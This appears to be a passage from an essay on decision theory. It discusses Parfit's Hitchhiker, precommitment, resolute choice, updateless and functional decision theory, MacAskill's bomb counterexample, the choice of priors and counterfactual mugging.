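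Greene points out that the phone gives her a different decision problem, because the traveller in the original story has no way to bind herself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational agents who do badly in such cases do so because they cannot bind themselves, not because they are irrational. Greene replies that one could equally blame their lack of charm, since a traveller who could charm the driver into helping would also get home. The driver leaves the original traveller behind simply because he expects her to keep the money.

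A precommitment can also come too late. Soares and Fallenstein consider a follower of CDT who can rewrite how she makes decisions. She would prepare for anyone who studies her afterwards, but not for people whose predictions rest on what they learned about her earlier, because she can't influence those predictions. Soares and Fallenstein think EDT has a similar defect, but a follower of EDT seems to have longer to commit. If the driver studied the traveller yesterday and she hasn't heard his decision, binding herself to pay is still evidence that he predicted she would pay, so a follower of EDT would do it. She loses this reason only when she learns his decision.

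In the standard case, she learns this by arriving in the city without having bound herself to anything. It is less clear whether she should then pay.

### Gauthier, McClennen and Parfit's reply

Gauthier thought she should. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasted straightforward maximizers, who always do what is best for them at the time, with constrained maximizers, who are disposed to keep advantageous agreements even when breaking them would be better for them. He held that if it is rational to adopt such a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. The hitchhiker would have benefited from being disposed to pay, so on his view she acts rationally when she pays.

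Parfit's drugged homeowner case is a reply to this step, because taking the drug was rational but the acts it produced were not. MacAskill judges acts and dispositions separately, and he takes a similar view of Parfit's Hitchhiker. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality", though, because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational.

But the drug case doesn't settle whether paying the driver is irrational. Gauthier could say that the drugged man has stopped reasoning, while the traveller is carrying out a plan that she understands and would have chosen. He would then have to explain why the plan's merits still matter once she has been rescued.

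He would also have to explain which plan the agent should follow. Greene restates Gauthier's proposal as a rule: an agent should do what a plan requires if following it maximized her expected utility at some earlier time. But during the drive into town, the driver has already decided to rescue the hitchhiker, so her best plan is to refuse to pay. The rule supports paying only if the earlier time is before the driver's decision.

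Edward McClennen's "resolute choice" (*Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, 1990) fixes the time by what the agent actually resolved. A resolute traveller sees at the roadside that paying is the best plan, resolves to follow it, and pays in the city because she resolved to. Parfit's point that nobody can decide to do what she knows she won't do doesn't rule this out, because the traveller expects to keep her resolutions.

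She has difficulty when she gets no warning. Suppose the driver finds her unconscious and predicts from her diary whether she will pay when she wakes up in the city and reads his bill. She never had a chance to resolve anything, so according to resolute choice she should keep the money, and a driver who foresees this leaves her in the desert. Greene raises the same objection using a Newcomb problem in which the agent first hears of the prediction when she has to choose. In a footnote, McClennen left open whether an agent should consider what she would have resolved if she had thought about it, but he didn't develop the idea.

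One remedy, proposed in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is to commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. A traveller who has made this "great commitment" pays, and the diary would show that she will. She may still regard the payment as irrational, since she pays out of something like loyalty to her past self. A follower of EDT could accept all this and still think that paying is irrational, provided that people can bind themselves just by resolving to.

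### Newcomb's problem with the box already open

Greene thinks these philosophers were all discussing one problem. Gauthier adapted a case from David Hume in which two farmers would both gain by helping each other harvest, but the farmer whose crops ripen first has nothing to gain by returning the help. In John Broome's example, a shepherd meets a wolf in a narrow pass. If the wolf attacks, half the flock will die of fright or fall over a cliff. Both would prefer that the wolf let the flock through and receive the juiciest lamb afterwards, but once the flock is safe, the shepherd would rather keep the lamb.

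Parfit assumed that other people can detect the agent's beliefs; Gauthier assumed the same of her dispositions, and Broome of her intentions. Greene treats these only as clues to what she will do, because a driver who knew that the hitchhiker would change her mind in the city wouldn't care what she believed at the roadside. With suitable stakes, all three cases become the transparent Newcomb problem, which Greene calls "open".

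He finds such problems in ordinary life too. A reluctant runner may get herself out of the house by promising herself three laps of the park instead of the usual four. After three laps, though, a fourth may seem best. If she foresees that she will run it, the promise doesn't motivate her and she stays at home. She plays the part of both the driver and the hitchhiker, and she does better if she can rely on herself to stop after three laps.

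### Choosing a policy before updating

Under updateless theories, an agent should always follow the policy that looked best before her observation. This holds even if she never resolved to do so, or did not yet exist when somebody predicted her choice.

Soares and Fallenstein explain the approach with a case of blackmail. A researcher who can perfectly predict a wealthy trading program can plant a virus that will cost both himself and the program at least $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He will plant it only if he is confident that the program will pay. If the program decides after the virus is in place, it pays, because $100 million is the smaller loss. The best policy is to refuse, because the researcher then never plants the virus. Soares and Fallenstein trace this way of choosing to Gauthier's later work, to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and to a proposal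 by the philosopher Christopher Meacham.

They argue that an agent who chooses policies can always copy one who conditions on her observations, but not the other way round. So choosing policies can never do worse, measured by the earlier probabilities. An agent who chooses policies can still use what she learns. MacAskill imagines someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches but has discovered that she prefers hummus, and objects that judging by her old beliefs would favour avocado. Demski answers, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, that the best policy even by her old beliefs is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer. Similarly, a traveller's policy could be to pay unless she learns that the driver was only guessing.

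Yudkowsky and Soares give two arguments for acting on the plan one would have committed to, besides the argument from utility. The first is that followers of EDT and CDT would both precommit to taking one box if they knew they would face transparent boxes. If it is rational to precommit to an act, they argue, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. An agent who does so doesn't need actual precommitments, which take foresight and sometimes money. Their second argument is that a correct theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends that its followers stop using it for future problems if they can.

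An evidentialist can accept that being predictable in this way is valuable and still deny that it gives the traveller a reason to pay. By the time she reaches the city, she has already received every benefit her predictability could bring. The argument therefore assumes, as Parfit denied, that if it was good to be disposed to act in a certain way, it is rational to act that way.

The other argument concerns the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Yet a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold that keeps her from seeing whether box B is full. With the blindfold, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem and expects $990,000, but if she can see, she expects only $11,000. As long as the predictor takes the blindfold into account, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it.

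In a similar version of Parfit's Hitchhiker, the traveller must authorise or refuse the payment while blindfolded in the car, before she knows whether the driver has taken her to the city or is about to leave her in the desert. Authorising the payment is then evidence that she is safe, so she authorises it. She therefore has reason to prefer a driver who doesn't let her know where she is until she has decided.

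This seems more troubling for EDT than the argument from precommitment, but it isn't decisive, because information can harm even people who reason well if others respond to what they will do with it, as the driver does. Still, an evidentialist would want to stay blindfolded even if the driver had already made his prediction, as long as she didn't know what it was. So she can't fully explain her preference by saying that the blindfold changes what he expects. Greene makes a related complaint about Newcomb's problem. The evidentialist knows that she would take both boxes if she saw that box B was full, and also if she saw that it was empty, but she takes only one when she can't see. She can answer that reasoning case by case is safe only when her choice isn't evidence about which case she is in. This is consistent, but it commits her to paying not to look.

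Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the other two arguments get their force from the argument from utility. If binding or blindfolding oneself got the best results, they would probably endorse those practices. So their case for paying depends on comparing how payers and refusers fare, and an evidentialist already disputes which travellers to compare.

### Paying without going fully updateless

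Even if the traveller should pay, it doesn't follow that she should adopt FDT, since an updateless version of EDT also pays. She may not need to be fully updateless to pay. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, an agent should choose as though she were settling what her decision procedure does wherever somebody predicts it. In the city, a traveller who follows this theory reasons that if her procedure had led her to refuse, the driver would have foreseen it and she would have died in the desert, so she pays.

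This is compatible with the finding that an updateful version of FDT takes both transparent boxes, because the two theories hold different things fixed. A follower of the updateful version assumes the box is still full when she imagines choosing differently, but a follower of timeless decision theory doesn't assume she is still in the city when she imagines refusing to pay.

Vivek Hebbar (2026) makes this difference explicit in *Operationalizing FDT*. He draws arrows from each fact to those that depend on it, and he counts the traveller's arrival in the city as depending on whether her procedure pays. Before she evaluates an act, she can forget the facts that depend on it, such as that she is in the city, and remember all the others, such as that she has $1,000 in the bank. She can also choose to disregard the causes of her act, as a follower of CDT does, or to treat the act as evidence about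 them.

| | Remembers that she is in the city | Forgets whatever depends on her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Disregards the causes of her act | Refuses | Pays |
| Treats her act as evidence about its causes | Refuses (ordinary EDT) | Pays |

Only the forgetting makes a difference to the driver. The two versions that pay can still disagree in other cases. Hebbar imagines someone who has proved that she will either burn $10 or soon die, but not both, although burning the money would do nothing to keep her alive. The evidential version burns the $10 and the other doesn't.

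It is hard to say what depends on a choice in the required sense. The dependence can't be ordinary causation, because the driver decides before the hitchhiker does. Hebbar starts from an intuitive guess about which logical facts depend on which, then checks it against how their probabilities are related. He grants that a proper version would not need the guess. Paying the driver requires only the partial forgetting, but his full theory never updates on observations at all, for the separate reason that this avoids counting the same evidence twice when an agent may be one of several copies.

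### The bomb

MacAskill's main counterexample to FDT involves two open boxes, Left and Right, and an agent who must take one. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

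Under FDT, she should take Left. If she is the sort of agent who takes Left, there is almost certainly no bomb, and she saves $100. By the earlier probabilities, this policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. But she can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the most utility. Under both EDT and CDT, she should take Right.

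MacAskill's description of the case leaves unclear what the simulated agent saw. If she saw that Left was empty, the best policy would be to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, and even an updateless agent would survive. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* specifies that the predictor foresees what the agent will do if she sees the bomb, and in that version an updateless agent takes Left and burns.

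Demski would again judge the agent by how she does across all the ways the case could turn out, and taking Left does best by that standard. But MacAskill's agent already knows how it turned out. The example also stipulates that she has no doubts about what the note says, although a real person facing the bomb should suspect that she had misread it, since a misreading is far likelier than the predictor's error.

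The bomb case also matters for the hitchhiker, because at the cash machine she knows exactly what paying and refusing will bring. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should refuse. Someone who wants to pay must therefore reject the principle, at least in that case, and then needs another reason to take Right in the bomb case. Partial forgetting doesn't provide one, because the bomb depends on the agent's choice just as the rescue does, so she would forget the bomb too.

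But the traveller who pays is alive because she is someone who pays, while the agent who takes Left has gained nothing from her policy. One could therefore hold that a person should follow the best earlier plan only when she has benefited from being disposed to follow it. She would then pay the driver and take Right. This seems more attractive than taking Left, though it gives up the claim that the best policy always settles what to do.

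### Whose probabilities?

An updateless agent needs a prior, the set of probabilities she uses before taking her observations into account. In the desert case the prior is given, because the driver is right 99% of the time and the traveller starts at the roadside. Outside such stories, it is less clear how far back in her history the agent should go to find her prior.

Greene shows why this matters by adding a second predictor to Newcomb's problem. Before the usual predictor makes his prediction, the second predictor gives the agent $1,000,000,000 if she foresees that the agent will take the extra $1,000. The equivalent in the desert case would be someone who had earlier given a fortune to people she expected to refuse to pay drivers. The traveller would commit herself to paying if she made the commitment at the roadside, but to refusing if she made it before the fortune was handed out. "The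 plan she would have committed to" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify when she would have made the commitment.

Greene thinks the agent should follow the plan she would have committed to at the beginning of her life or, as he prefers, at the beginning of everything. Meacham's theory instead uses her initial credences, which might be those she would have with no evidence at all. Greene objects that an agent with no evidence wouldn't know whether the driver's prediction was past or future. If she thought each equally likely, and saw a benefit in committing only if the prediction was future, she would refuse to pay any price above $500,000, even to a nearly perfect driver. This objection seems to apply mainly to a causal version of the theory. On an evidential version, her policy is evidence about the prediction even if the driver has already made it, because she has set aside any evidence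 of what the driver predicted.

Demski, who defends updateless theories, concedes that needing a prior is a drawback. EDT requires only the agent's current beliefs, while an updateless agent must also decide what her prior contains, including which mathematical truths to assume.

### Paying when one has gained nothing

Counterfactual mugging applies the updateless view to a more demanding case than the hitchhiker's. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he asks her for the $100.

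If the predictor never errs, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore hands over the $100. But the traveller who pays the driver has been rescued, whereas this agent has received nothing and never will. Someone who follows a plan only if she has benefited from it would refuse. Someone who forgets only what depends on her choice would also refuse, because she would still know how the coin landed, which doesn't depend on her choice.

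Defenders of paying can say that she would have accepted the gamble before the toss, and that losing on tails doesn't make it a bad gamble. That explains why she would have bound herself to pay, but it gives her a reason to pay now only if she still cares about what would have happened to her had the coin landed heads.

The case becomes harder if the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with even counting as heads and odd as tails. If the digit is odd, the agent could never have won the $10,000, because the digit is the same in every possible world. She will favour paying only if she uses a prior on which the digit is uncertain, even after she has learned it. Under Hebbar's theory, the agent does not pay in such cases unless she is also updateless about logical facts, though she still pays the driver.
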